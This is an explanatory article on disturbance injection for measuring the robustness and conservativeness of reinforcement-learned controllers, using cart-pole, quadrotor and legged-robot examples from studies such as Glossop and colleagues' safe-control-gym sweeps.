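# Disturbance injection as a test of robustness and conservativeness in learned controllers

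## What do robustness and conservativeness mean for a controller?

A controller is the rule by which a machine turns sensor readings into motor commands. Engineers have traditionally derived such rules from the equations of motion. In reinforcement learning, a program instead tries out actions and adjusts the rule to increase a numerical reward. The resulting rule is usually a neural network, and nobody can tell from its weights how the machine will behave when a gust hits it or a sensor drifts.

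In disturbance injection, a tester adds a disturbance of known size to the sensors, the motors or the machine itself, records what happens, and repeats the test with larger disturbances until the controller fails. This shows how robust the controller is, meaning how much disturbance it tolerates. With some further measurements, the test can also show whether the controller is conservative, meaning more cautious than the disturbances require. Both terms are easy to use loosely, so it helps to define them using one small machine as an example.

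### The closed loop

The machine is a cart-pole, a cart on a straight track with a pole hinged on top. The pole falls over unless the controller pushes the cart sideways to keep the hinge underneath it. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark suite for comparing controllers, describes the cart-pole's state with four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity.

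At each time step, the controller (also called the policy or the agent) receives an observation, which equals the state if the sensors are perfect. It then outputs an action, here a horizontal force on the cart. The dynamics, the cart and pole's law of motion, determine the next state, the sensors produce a new observation, and the loop repeats. An episode is one run of this loop. *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (Glossop, Panerati and colleagues, 2022) limits episodes to 250 steps. A failure is an outcome the tester has declared unacceptable beforehand, such as the pole tilting past a set angle.

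The reward measures how well the task is going. The traditional cart-pole reward is one point for each step the pole is upright, so the total is the number of steps the controller kept it up. Other rewards subtract penalties for being far from a target position and for using force. The choice of reward strongly affects what a test can detect.

In symbols, the loop advances by

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t); θ)

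where x is the state, u the action, w the disturbance and θ the list of physical constants. For the cart-pole, θ holds the mass of the cart, the mass of the pole and the pole's length. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a survey that covers both control theory and reinforcement learning, use nearly the same equation without a separate θ. In the nominal condition w is zero and θ has the values used in training or design.

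### Disturbance and parameter mismatch

A disturbance w(t) is an input that the controller does not choose, such as a tap on the pole, wind, or a motor that delivers slightly the wrong force. Sensor noise also counts, although it affects the state indirectly, by corrupting the observation from which the controller computes its action. A parameter mismatch is a lasting difference between the parameters θ of the system under test and those used in training, such as a longer pole. Control theorists often speak of "plant-model mismatch", which *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch* (2026) describes as the situation where a controller comes from a surrogate model but runs on the true plant.

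The cart-pole shows why disturbances and parameter changes deserve separate names. Consider a 1 kg cart and a 0.1 kg pole whose half-length is 0.5 m. When the pole is nearly upright, the equations of motion that Yuan and colleagues give put its angular acceleration at about 15.8φ − 1.46F rad/s², where φ is the lean in radians and F is the force in newtons. A motor error of 1 N shifts this acceleration by 1.46 rad/s² whatever the state. Doubling the pole's length instead halves both coefficients, to 7.9 and 0.73, so its effect is zero when the pole is upright and the force is zero, and generally grows with the lean and the force.

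Researchers often rewrite a mismatch between the model and the real system as a disturbance. *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) suggests modelling higher friction at test time as an extra force at the points of contact. *Disturbance-adaptive Model Predictive Control for Bounded Average Constraint Violations* (2025) defines a "total disturbance" for a linear system with true matrices A and B and modelled matrices Ā and B̄.

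w̄(t) = (A − Ā)x(t) + (B − B̄)u(t) + w(t).

The effect of a longer pole can be written as a disturbance term added to the original dynamics, but that term depends on the state and the action, and therefore on the controller. If a tester gives two controllers the same longer pole, the one that keeps the pole nearly upright and uses little force will be subject to a smaller total disturbance than the one that swings it about. A prescribed push or noise signal is the same for both controllers.

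### Robust to what?

We can't say whether a controller is robust without first specifying the system, the property of interest, the set of perturbations and the measure of how far the property may change. Schwarze, Jiang and colleagues (2024) make this point about bacteria in *Structural robustness and vulnerability of networks*, using a framework that Alderson and Doyle proposed for systems in general.

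Once the system is fixed, defining robustness for a controller requires a disturbance set W, such as all sideways pushes on the cart of up to 3 N, and a performance limit, such as no falls within 250 steps. The controller is robust to W at that limit if it meets the limit under every disturbance in W. If the disturbances are random, a tester will usually have to accept a controller that meets the limit in a required share of trials.

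Leaving W unspecified can reverse the verdict on whether a controller is robust. Yuan and colleagues tested a controller trained with RAP, an algorithm that trains the controller against a population of learned adversaries. In their set-up, the adversaries disturbed the controller's input. The controller handled input noise well, as expected from this training, but handled a changed pole length less well.

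A controller can be made robust by design or through training. In robust control, the engineer specifies bounded disturbances in advance, derives a controller that remains stable under all of them, and leaves it unchanged afterwards. A learned controller can become robust by training against adversaries, as with RAP, or through domain randomisation, which means training on many versions of the system with randomly drawn parameters. Inherent robustness is the tolerance to disturbances that a controller has without any of these methods. In the experiments of Glossop and colleagues, any robustness in two of the controllers was inherent, since they were trained with the standard learning algorithms PPO and SAC and were not exposed to injected disturbances until the test. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CrazyFlie 2.X Quadrotor* (2023) uses the term in the same sense for a small drone.

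Control theory also has results on robustness, mostly for model predictive control, in which the controller uses a model to plan a short sequence of actions at every step. Such controllers often tolerate small disturbances that the model omits, though *Model predictive control of linear systems with preview information* (2018) also cites documented cases of zero robustness.

The line between inherent and trained robustness is slightly blurred in reinforcement learning. Glossop and colleagues randomised the starting state in training, and reinforcement learning algorithms routinely try random actions. Even a controller trained without deliberate disturbances has probably had plenty of practice at recovering from awkward positions.

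### Caution that buys nothing

Staying safe under disturbances can require a controller to give up some performance. Li and colleagues distinguish the states that satisfy a safety constraint now from the robust invariant set, the smaller set of states from which some controller can keep satisfying the constraint under the worst disturbances. Because it has to allow for disturbances, this set is also smaller than the corresponding set for an undisturbed system. A cart that must stay on its track when someone shoves it has to keep away from the ends, and the added safety justifies any time it loses by doing so.

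Conservativeness is the performance a controller gives up beyond what robustness requires. For a controller that meets the failure limit under the actual disturbances, it is the difference between the best performance any controller could reach while meeting that limit and the controller's own performance. The best possible performance is rarely known, so testers compare against the best controller anyone has found, which tends to understate the loss.

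The method of Li and colleagues shows where such loss can come from. The first stage of their algorithm produces the safest possible controller, which always picks the action that keeps the system furthest from the edge of the safe region. But as they point out, any action that keeps the system inside the robust invariant set is safe, so a controller can choose whichever of these actions has the highest reward. A controller that always takes the safest action can miss that reward.

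The extreme case is a machine that does nothing. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes "paralysis", in which a robot keeps evaluating plans but does not take the first step. Typical causes include a safety monitor that forbids slightly risky cells, an energy rule that penalises starting from rest, and several routes that are almost equally good. Together, these make waiting score slightly better than moving each time the robot replans.

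Control engineers also call a bound or certificate "conservative" when it is pessimistic. *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control* (2021) uses "conservativeness of the bound" about an estimate of how far the model may be wrong. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety certificate as a function h of the state such that the region where h ≥ 0 lies within the permitted states, and from every point in that region some control keeps the system inside it. A conservative certificate covers fewer states than it could. For example, it might cover the cart-pole only up to a lean of 5 degrees when the motor can recover from much more.

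A pessimistic bound affects a controller's behaviour only if the controller relies on it, not if an analyst computes it after the controller is finished. Brunke and colleagues explain that in robust predictive control, a generous estimate of the uncertainty forces the planner to keep a wide margin from every constraint, which usually reduces performance. In one simulated case in *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vanishing Conservativeness Under Persistency of Excitation* (2024), a conservative constraint stayed active for the whole run and the inputs did not follow the desired ones, even as the desired control improved. Choosing a small bound is also risky because the true disturbance may exceed it, as *A model predictive control framework with robust stability guarantees under unbounded disturbances* (2022) notes.

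A pessimistic bound in the design can make a controller timid, but a learned controller can also be timid without one, for example because its training reward included a large penalty for falls and only a small bonus for progress. It is clearer to keep "conservativeness" for the behaviour and to call a bound "pessimistic".

### Safety filters

Much of the caution in practical systems comes from a safety filter, a separate component that checks each action the controller proposes and replaces or alters the unsafe ones. Wang and colleagues divide the filter into a monitor, which checks whether the proposed action preserves safety; a fallback policy, which can keep the system safe on its own; and an intervention scheme, which determines the final action. Some filters switch to the fallback only at the edge of the safe region. This restricts the controller least in principle, but it can make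 the machine jitter if the controller keeps steering it towards the edge. Others compute the safe action closest to the proposed one. The base filter in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) tracks how much room would be left if the vehicle started braking now, and mixes braking into the controller's command when that room falls below a threshold. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes the ideal filter as the least restrictive one that prevents every future failure. Interventions beyond those of the ideal filter are a likely source of avoidable loss.

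### Two controllers on the same track

Suppose the cart has to travel one metre and hold the pole up at the far end. The brisk controller uses forces of up to 5 N and accelerates at 1 m/s². The still controller never uses more than 0.5 N and hardly leaves its starting point.

Under very light pushes, neither controller ever drops the pole, so both have a failure rate of zero. Both also earn full reward if the reward counts upright steps, although only one of them has done the job. Larger pushes reveal a difference that could not be predicted from the failure rate. The equations of motion show that a force F can bring back a pole leaning at rest only if the tangent of the lean angle is less than F divided by the total weight, which is 10.8 N here. The limit is about 25 degrees for the brisk controller and less than 3 degrees for the still one, which looked safe because the earlier pushes were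 too light.

Now allow the still controller 5 N as well, on the understanding that it uses the force to catch the pole and never to travel. It can recover from 25 degrees at any moment. The brisk controller cannot, because a cart accelerating at 1 m/s² has to lean its pole almost 6 degrees into the motion, which leaves about 19 degrees to spare. (This simplifies matters by treating a push as a sudden extra lean and ignoring the ends of the track.)

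If the pushes add at most 10 degrees of lean, both controllers survive every push, and the still controller's failure to travel is entirely avoidable. If they add 22 degrees, the brisk controller falls whenever it is pushed in the wrong direction while accelerating, while the still one never falls. A tester who looked only at failure rates would choose the still controller. But a third controller could accelerate at about 0.5 m/s², keep its lean under 3 degrees, survive the same pushes and arrive after roughly 1.4 times the brisk controller's travel time. Safety under these pushes requires that extra travel time, and the rest of the still controller's loss is conservativeness.

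## How is a disturbance sweep carried out?

A little algebra was enough to find the largest lean from which the brisk and still controllers could recover, but for a large neural network a tester has to measure the limit. A disturbance sweep does this by repeating one test at a series of magnitudes and holding everything else fixed. Deciding what has to be held fixed is much of the work.

### Freezing the controller

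The tester first stops all learning so that every push tests the same controller. *Collision-Free Is Not Enough* (2026), which concerns robots with wheeled legs, keeps its learned walking and stair-climbing controllers frozen in every experiment. *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control* (Banuş, Saranlı and Ankaralı, 2026), which tests controllers for a simulated four-legged robot, also fixes the statistics that rescale the network's inputs and switches off the random variation in ground friction used in training. Controllers that adapt to the machine while running can also go through a sweep, provided the adaptation rule stays the same.

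A single training run may give unusually good or bad results, so Banuş and colleagues trained three copies of their controller from different random seeds. All three survived every push of up to 2 m/s. The copies differed most near the limit, where the standard deviation of their survival rates was 14.7 percentage points for leftward pushes of 4 m/s.

### Where the disturbance enters

Glossop and colleagues inject disturbances in three places. An observation disturbance changes what the controller reads, an action disturbance changes the command sent to the motors, and a dynamics disturbance is an outside force on the machine, such as wind. Besides the cart-pole, they test a quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) that moves only in a vertical plane.

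| Entry point | Cart-pole | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Cart position (m) and velocity (m/s), pole angle (rad) and angular velocity (rad/s) | Horizontal and vertical position (m) and velocity (m/s), pitch angle (rad) and pitch rate (rad/s) |
| Actions | Force on the cart (N) | Motor thrusts (N) |
| Dynamics | Tap on the pole (N) | Wind force at the centre of mass (N) |

The size of each disturbance has to be chosen with its units in mind, because the same number may be harder to cope with in one variable than in another. On the cart-pole, for example, setting all four observation errors to 0.15 shifts the cart's apparent position by 15 cm and the pole's apparent lean by almost 9 degrees.

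Forces at different entry points cannot be compared newton for newton either. The equations that gave 1.46 rad/s² for a 1 N motor error, extended to include a force on the pole, give 14.6 rad/s² for a 1 N tap at the pole's centre of mass and 30.7 rad/s² for a 1 N tap at its top. Glossop and colleagues describe the tap as acting at the top in their main experiments and at the centre of mass in their supplementary ones. One newton at the top disturbs the pole 21 times as much as one newton of motor error, which matters for their finding that controllers tolerate action disturbances better than dynamics disturbances.

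The size of the machine also matters. Glossop and colleagues test a 27 g drone, so a wind force of 0.1 N is more than a third of its weight. In *A Simulation Evaluation Suite for Robust Adaptive Quadcopter Control*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025) simulate a 0.75 kg quadrotor, and the same force is just over 1% of its weight.

Zhang and colleagues also inject delay, which disturbs the action but is measured in seconds. Their software holds back each command for a fixed time while the sensor readings arrive promptly. The tester lengthens the delay until the drone strays more than a set distance from its path. One conventional controller, flying a circle, was stable with a delay of 0.06 s and unstable at 0.07 s. They note that a different path or permitted distance could change this limit.

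### The shape of the disturbance

A force of 3 N can be a brief knock or a steady push, and a controller may withstand one but fail under the other. Glossop and colleagues use five disturbance shapes.

White noise takes a new random value at every time step and imitates the natural randomness of sensors, motors and surroundings. Its magnitude is a standard deviation, so individual values can exceed it. If the noise is normally distributed, it will exceed twice the stated magnitude at about 11 of the 250 steps in an episode. But much of the noise cancels out because it pushes in both directions.

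A step disturbance jumps to a fixed value early in the episode and stays there. It tests whether the controller can find a new balance. Suppose the motor always adds 1 N. The cart can stand still under an upright pole only if the controller constantly commands −1 N. A controller that reads only the current state and commands zero force at the target position cannot hold the cart there, so at best the cart will settle somewhere else.

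An impulse disturbance lasts only two time steps and tests recovery from a knock. Because it is so short, a tester may need a far larger range of magnitudes. *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym* (Glossop, 2022) compares controllers under an action step of 4.5 N and an action impulse of 110 N.

The effect of a short push depends mainly on the momentum it delivers, which is force multiplied by duration, so reporting the force alone is not enough. *Sequential Recovery Updates for Learned Controllers under Successful-Trajectory Preservation* (2026) pushes a 35 kg simulated humanoid at the pelvis for 0.1 s. The two pushes finally chosen deliver about 79 and 91 N·s, so the forces are roughly 790 and 910 N. Banuş and colleagues instead change the robot's velocity instantaneously. For their 15 kg robot, a jump of 2 m/s delivers 30 N·s, the same as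 a 150 N push lasting 0.2 s. They repeated the test on their own controller, but not on the ones they compared it with, using 0.2 s pushes of matching momentum, and survival followed similar trends.

The sawtooth and triangle waves continue throughout the episode, so the controller has no quiet period in which to recover. A sawtooth repeatedly climbs steadily to a peak and drops straight back, which combines a slow drift with sudden jolts. A triangle wave climbs and descends at the same rate, so it is closer to a smooth oscillation. If either wave runs between zero and its peak, it also applies an average push of half the peak in one direction, which poses some of the same difficulty as a step.

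Glossop varied the height of these waves and kept their period, direction and offset fixed, so the results apply to only one period. Waves with a period closer to that of the natural sway of the cart and its controller might topple the pole at a lower peak. Testing this would require a second sweep that varies the period.

### Changing the machine

A tester can also sweep a physical parameter. Glossop and colleagues vary the pole's length and mass and the drone's mass. The procedure is much the same as for a force, but the sweep starts from the training value and runs in both directions, since a pole can be too short as well as too long.

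*From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (2026) loads a simulated walking robot with 0, 2.5 and 5 kg and runs 100 episodes for each combination of trained controller, terrain and payload. The robot survives an episode if it neither flips over nor hits its body on anything. Every training recipe reached at least 99.7% survival overall. This supports the claim that the robot can carry 5 kg over those terrains, but the sweep did not establish its maximum payload.

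Physical parameters also depend on one another. Zhang and colleagues point out that if a tester varies mass and inertia independently by up to 50%, some combinations will have less mass but more inertia, which is physically inconsistent. They therefore draw a single random factor for the drone's arm length and scale mass by its cube and inertia by its fifth power, so arms 10% longer give 33% more mass and 61% more inertia. They then vary every parameter by up to 20% in either direction, since real drones do not follow the scaling exactly.

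Some tests combine a disturbance with a parameter mismatch. In Zhang and colleagues' payload test, a weight attaches to the drone or drops off at a random moment in flight. The drone has to cope with a sudden jolt and then a lasting change in its mass, balance and inertia.

### Magnitudes, starting states and random seeds

A sweep should include a magnitude of zero. All the controllers that Banuş and colleagues tested completed every undisturbed episode, so the later failures came from the pushes, not from an inability to walk. Zhang and colleagues found that a learned quadrotor controller called xadap averaged a heading error of 14 degrees in calm air, while the six other controllers averaged less than 1 degree. Without the calm flights, a tester could have attributed xadap's error to the wind.

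The range of disturbance magnitudes should extend up to levels at which the controllers fail. Glossop and colleagues manually tuned their ranges to run from levels at which most or all controllers succeeded to levels at which all of them failed. In practice, manual tuning means doing a few rough trial runs before the real test.

The starting state can matter as much as the disturbance. Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, tested a learned controller for the J-turn, in which a reversing car spins through 180 degrees and drives on forwards. When the manoeuvre began 0.5 s after the simulator placed the car on the road, the controller failed every trial, probably because the car was still settling on its suspension. With longer waits, it passed 17% to 27% of trials. A tester who used only the 0.5 s wait would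 have concluded that the controller never works.

Glossop and colleagues start every test episode from the same state, which makes comparisons between controllers simple but leaves other starting states untested. Banuş and colleagues randomise the robot's pose and the point in its stride at which the push arrives. A tester can also sweep the starting state, as *Collision-Free Is Not Enough* does by varying the angle at which a robot approaches a staircase. The controller passes 98.7% of trials when the heading error is below 5 degrees and 32.7% when it is above 25 degrees.

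If the disturbances are random, every controller should receive the same ones, which can be done by fixing the seed of the random number generator. *Energy-Based Policy Orchestration* (2026) compares its controllers under identical commands, terrain and disturbance schedules. Over 768 episodes with pushes, the fall rates of two controllers differed by 1.82 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 3.39). Using the same pushes helps to detect a difference this small, because neither controller can do better just by drawing easier ones.

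Repeating an episode adds information only if something in it varies. *Simulation-Based Evaluation of Residual DDPG-Augmented Computed Torque Control* (2026), which simulates a rehabilitation robot for the legs, repeats its tests with ten seeds. The results vary between seeds in the tests with disturbances. The undisturbed tests and those that only change parameters contain nothing random, so every seed gives the same result. The same could happen in the step tests of Glossop and colleagues, where all 25 episodes have the same starting state, step onset and step size. If the simulator and the controller also have no randomness, the 25 episodes are identical and give no more information than one.

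### Recording the outcome and deciding when to stop

The tester has to define failure with numerical limits. Banuş and colleagues count a failure if, within 5.5 s of the push, the robot's body touches something with a force above 1 N, rolls more than 0.8 rad or pitches more than 1 rad. *Sequential Recovery Updates for Learned Controllers under Successful-Trajectory Preservation* counts a fall when the humanoid's root, the reference point on its body, drops below 35 cm or its upright axis tilts more than about 75 degrees.

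Measurements other than failures are also worth recording. Zhang and colleagues' suite, for example, reports how far the drone strays from its intended position and heading. The suite contains seven quadrotor controllers, most of them conventional, and a stress test that automatically raises the disturbance until the success rate falls to a chosen level, such as 10%, or the disturbance reaches the end of its range.

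In one example, three conventional controllers fly in gusty wind over 100 trials, with the wind speed rising from 0 to 5 m/s in steps of 1 m/s. All three succeed in 100% of flights at every speed, so the test stops only because it reaches the end of the range. Their position and heading errors grow as the wind strengthens, an effect that the success rate doesn't show.

The discrepancy arises because a flight fails only if the drone strays more than 5 m from its intended position. In calm air, these controllers typically have a position error of 3.5 to 7.4 cm, so their tracking could become dozens of times worse without causing a failure. The example shows that their margin for this limit is above 5 m/s, but a stricter limit might have produced failures within the range.

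In the suite's payload example, a conventional controller without adaptation degrades badly as the maximum payload rises from zero to twice the drone's mass, while xadap and a conventional adaptive controller keep high success rates. The magnitude in this test is that maximum, and the software draws payloads at random from the range below it, so the success rate at each setting includes flights with lighter loads. If the draws are uniform and a drone fails whenever the payload exceeds its own mass and succeeds otherwise, half of the flights at the highest setting will still succeed. The success rate will not fall to 10% until the maximum reaches ten times the drone's mass.

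### A tool for the whole procedure

Yuan and colleagues' safe-control-gym already provides most of this for the cart-pole and for quadrotors that move in one or two dimensions. The tester can add white noise, steps or impulses to the actions and observations, and apply outside forces to the system. The tester can also randomise the starting state, the masses, the pole length and the quadrotor's moment of inertia. A second program can control the outside forces, which allows training against an adversary.

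At each time step, the software returns the reward and the value of every constraint the tester has set, such as a maximum lean or a maximum force. The tester can use these values to calculate the share of time the machine violates a constraint. A configuration file stores the settings so someone else can repeat the sweep exactly.

Because safe-control-gym supplies the equations of motion in symbolic form, conventional controllers that need a model can go through the same sweep as learned ones. It is also fast enough that Yuan and colleagues simulated 10 to 20 seconds of motion per second of computing on a laptop. But the simulation is simplified. Zhang and colleagues argue that a quadrotor confined to two dimensions misses aerodynamic and inertial effects that matter for realistic evaluation, and they built their own suite on a simulator that models flight in three dimensions.

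### Fixed grid or adaptive search

With a fixed grid, the tester chooses all the magnitudes in advance and runs every one. An adaptive search uses the results so far to choose the next magnitude. Suppose we want to know how hard we must push the cart before fewer than half of the episodes end with the pole upright. We run 25 episodes at each magnitude, and the true answer, which we don't know, is 5.3 N.

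A grid from 0 to 16 N in steps of 1 N has 17 magnitudes and needs 425 episodes. A tester who works upwards and stops at the first failing magnitude, as in the stress test of Zhang and colleagues, stops at 6 N after 175 episodes. Bisection starts by checking 0 N, which passes, and 16 N, which fails. It then tests the midpoint, 8 N, which fails, followed by 4 N (passes), 6 N (fails) and 5 N (passes). Six magnitudes and 150 episodes place the limit between 5 and 6 N. The advantage grows with the precision required:

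| Method | Episodes to locate the limit within 1 N | Episodes to locate it within 0.25 N |
|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 425 | 1,625 |
| Upwards until failure | 175 | 575 |
| Bisection | 150 | 200 |

Bisection can go wrong by chance near the limit. If the controller survives 45% of pushes at some magnitude, there is about a 30% chance that it will survive at least 13 of 25 episodes. The search then moves to the wrong half of the range and does not return unless the tester repeats a magnitude. Bisection also assumes that a controller that fails at one magnitude will fail at all larger ones. A full grid would reveal an exception, and it also produces the whole survival curve.

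The saving can be much smaller when several parameters vary at once. Chandra Shekar and colleagues varied six settings of the J-turn test, including the weather, the wait before the start and the car's speed as it begins to turn. Two others, the time of day and the length of the run after the manoeuvre, served to check the set-up because they should have made no difference. The controller passed 16.8% of trials by day and 17.0% by night. It passed 195 of the 1,152 combinations in the full grid.

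They then ran an adaptive search on the same results. The search tried the extreme combinations first, bisected between any pass and failure on the same line, tested the middle of the range, and finally checked all the neighbours of every pass. It needed 631 trials, or 55% of the grid, including 411 to check neighbours. It found 181 of the 195 passes. The 14 it missed lay in two small regions surrounded by failures, where all 68 combinations it tried failed.

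A tester can also combine the two methods. Banuş and colleagues ran a grid of six directions and ten magnitudes from 0.5 to 5 m/s, with 100 episodes at each point, or 6,000 per controller. Backward pushes of 5 m/s did not bring survival below half, so a follow-up test used stronger pushes in that direction alone until survival fell past that mark, at about 5.15 m/s. They left these extra trials out of the grid average.

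## Do controllers trained without disturbances withstand them?

Controllers trained without disturbances usually tolerate small ones, but ordinary training does not guarantee that they will. Some fail under disturbances far smaller than any error an engineer would think worth modelling. Control theory explains how both outcomes can arise, and disturbance sweeps show which disturbances learned controllers withstand.

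### Guarantees for sufficiently small disturbances

The reassuring results concern model predictive control (MPC), which carries out only the first action of each plan before planning again. Allan, Bates and colleagues (2016), in *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC*, prove that a broad class of these controllers tolerates small disturbances even though the planner ignores them. Their definition of tolerance has the form

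|x(k)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, k) + γ(‖w‖)

where |x(k)| is the distance from the target after k steps and ‖w‖ is the size of the largest disturbance, including measurement errors. The β term fades to zero as time passes. The γ term is zero without disturbances and grows with them. The system therefore ends up near its target, and larger disturbances may leave it further away.

The proof relies on reusing the old plan. At each step, the controller can keep the rest of its previous plan and add one action at the end. Without disturbances, this new plan has a lower cost than the previous one. A small disturbance puts the system in a slightly different state, which raises the new plan's cost slightly, but the cost still falls from one step to the next as long as the system is well away from its target. The proof requires a model and a cost function without sudden jumps. Allan and colleagues also penalize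 violations of limits on the state, such as the ends of a track, instead of forbidding them, because a disturbance can make a violation unavoidable.

Without such conditions, a controller can lose this tolerance entirely. Allan and colleagues recount that *Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust* (Grimm, Tuna and colleagues, 2004) presents controllers that stabilise the undisturbed system but fail under arbitrarily small disturbances. An earlier paper from the same group, *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control* (2003), links the problem to hard limits on the state and to short plans that must end in a prescribed region. Such controllers can switch between two very different plans when the state changes only slightly. A disturbance that repeatedly pushes the state back across the boundary between the two plans can stop the system from ever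 reaching its target.

The output of most neural networks used as controllers varies continuously with the input, so it cannot jump in this way, although it can still change very steeply. This gives some reason to expect that a network that stabilises the undisturbed system will also tolerate small disturbances. But the theorem of Allan and colleagues establishes only that a positive limit exists, without giving its size. Rawlings (2025), in the lecture *Nonlinear model predictive control*, notes that every control system fails under large disturbances, and gives the example of the Fukushima nuclear reactor and the tsunami.

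### A margin of less than 1%

A positive limit can be too small to be useful. In 1978, John Doyle published an example from linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control, where the system is linear, random noise affects both its motion and its sensors, and the controller minimises the average of a weighted sum of squared errors and squared forces. The optimal controller estimates the full state from the sensor readings and responds in proportion to the estimate. Doyle showed that this controller's margin can be arbitrarily small.

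Venkataraman and Seiler revisit this example in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018), with a controller that updates every 0.1 s and a sensor that reads only one of the system's two state variables. The optimal controller keeps the system stable only if the motor's strength is between 0.9802 and 1.0007 times its value in the model, so a motor that is 0.1% too strong makes the system unstable. An optimal controller that can read the whole state has provably good margins, so the weakness comes from having to estimate part of the state.

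Reinforcement learning can have the same problem because it searches for the same optimum by trial and error. Venkataraman and Seiler tried 100,000 random settings of a four-parameter controller and kept the one with the highest reward. Its cost was 8% above the optimum, and it remained stable only for motor strengths between 0.9626 and 1.0059 times the nominal value. They point out that such a controller could work in simulation but fail on the real machine, or work on one robot but fail on another of the same type.

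In their other example, a simplified flexible aircraft, the training reward was a poor guide to robustness. They ran the search 100 times and obtained controllers with costs between 0.0076 and 0.0087, all fairly close to the optimum of 0.0072. Yet the least robust controller was guaranteed to tolerate only a 1.2% increase in motor strength, and the most robust almost 40%.

Asking for better performance can even reduce robustness. In Doyle's example, the margins shrink as the reward penalises state errors more heavily relative to force.

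### Does random exploration help?

Some learning algorithms may produce robustness as a by-product. Maximum-entropy training rewards the controller for varying its actions as well as for doing the task, and Eysenbach and Levine have argued that this gives some robustness. Intuitively, a controller that has to succeed while its actions vary at random can't rely on a manoeuvre that works only if every action is exact.

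*Deep reinforcement learning in applied control* (Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani, 2026) also lists robustness among the theoretical benefits of this kind of training. But random actions resemble an action disturbance much more than a faulty sensor or a longer pole, so there is less reason to expect robustness in those two cases.

### The 2022 sweep

Glossop and colleagues provided an early systematic test. They trained controllers for the cart-pole with four algorithms:

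- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) makes well-rewarded actions more likely but limits how far each update can change the controller.
- SAC (soft actor-critic) is a maximum-entropy method.
- RARL (robust adversarial reinforcement learning) trains the controller alongside an adversary, a second learner that applies forces to destabilise it.
- RAP extends RARL to a population of adversaries, so that the controller does not just learn to beat a single opponent.

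The controllers were trained without disturbances, except for the adversaries in RARL and RAP. Each step of a test episode earned a score between 0 and 1, which fell as the cart and pole moved away from their target state or the controller used more force. The table shows how the average score changed under disturbances.

| Disturbance | Dynamics (tap on the pole) | Actions | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
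| White noise | Steady decline, similar for all four | Small loss, RAP highest | Small loss, PPO highest at high noise |
| Step | Large loss even for small steps, RARL marginally ahead | PPO almost ideal up to about 5 N, SAC fails early | Steep fall once balance is lost, PPO best overall |
| Impulse | Sharp fall, PPO best | Sharp fall, RAP fails at lower magnitudes than the others | Little effect even at very high magnitudes |
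| Sawtooth wave | Low tolerance, RARL ahead at low amplitudes | PPO best, SAC especially weak | All quickly fall to zero |
| Triangle wave | Much like sawtooth, SAC slightly worse | Much like sawtooth | All fall to zero even earlier |

PPO's result for step disturbances to the action is the clearest case of inherent robustness. A constant error of 5 N is almost half the combined weight of the cart and pole, and the controller was trained without disturbances of this kind.

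Glossop and colleagues conclude that the controllers withstand action disturbances better than disturbances to the dynamics or observations. But forces at these entry points can't be compared newton for newton. A 5 N action step has the same immediate effect on the pole as a tap of only about 0.24 N at its top. The controllers may therefore be less sensitive to taps, relative to motor errors, than they appear from the raw numbers.

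False readings made the controllers fail only when they persisted. The controllers coped well with white noise in their observations and barely reacted to impulses. Suppose the angle sensor always reads 0.1 rad too high, and the controller responds to 0.1 rad of lean as strongly as it does to 1 m of displacement. The cart can then come to rest only where the two responses cancel, which is 1 m from its target. A false reading that lasts two steps causes only two wrong actions before the controller receives correct readings again.

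SAC's results give little support to the idea that maximum-entropy training makes a controller especially robust. SAC scored slightly higher than the others under small action steps but failed quickly as the steps grew, even though its random exploration should help most against action disturbances. One implementation on one task doesn't refute the theoretical argument, but it suggests the effect can be too small to matter.

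### Did training against adversaries help?

RARL and RAP had no consistent advantage over PPO. In the study's supplementary experiments, RARL's adversary pushed on the pole and RAP's disturbed the action. RARL was slightly better than PPO under stronger taps, and RAP was better under action noise. But when the action disturbance was an impulse, RAP failed at lower magnitudes than PPO, SAC and RARL. When Glossop and colleagues replayed the sawtooth episodes, they saw RARL and RAP fail more often than PPO and SAC.

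Robust training can still help, but an adversary trains the controller against only the disturbances it can produce, and how far that training carries over to others depends partly on the adversary's strength. With the two strongest adversaries, RARL had less than half of PPO's error under taps and about a third of it when Glossop and colleagues multiplied the cart-pole's physical parameters by 1.5, but it did much worse than PPO in the nominal condition.

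Another algorithm, WCPG, trains without disturbances but gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. With the parameters again multiplied by 1.5, PPO had a root-mean-square error of 17.7, while versions of WCPG had errors between 5.7 and 10.3. The versions that weighted bad outcomes more heavily were not consistently more robust, so it is hard to say whether the weighting caused the improvement. On the quadrotor, which had to follow a circular path, WCPG did worse than the other methods and caught up only under large disturbances.

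### Noise in training and variety in training

A natural remedy for fragility is to include disturbances in training. Glossop and colleagues tried this in two ways, with opposite results.

The first experiment trained PPO and RAP with various levels of white noise for a million steps and tested each controller across a range of noise levels. The controllers trained without noise generally did best, even in noisy tests. Training with noise on the dynamics improved scores slightly when the test noise was also high, but lowered them elsewhere. Action noise in training made little difference up to a certain level, above which scores fell sharply. Observation noise in training reduced scores almost to zero.

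Glossop and colleagues also trained PPO with noise on the dynamics for 1.5 million and 2 million steps, in case the noisy tasks needed more training. These controllers still did worse than the one trained without noise, and the small gains at high test noise shrank. Glossop and colleagues suggest that the controllers may be unable to learn the behaviour of the cart-pole and the noise at the same time.

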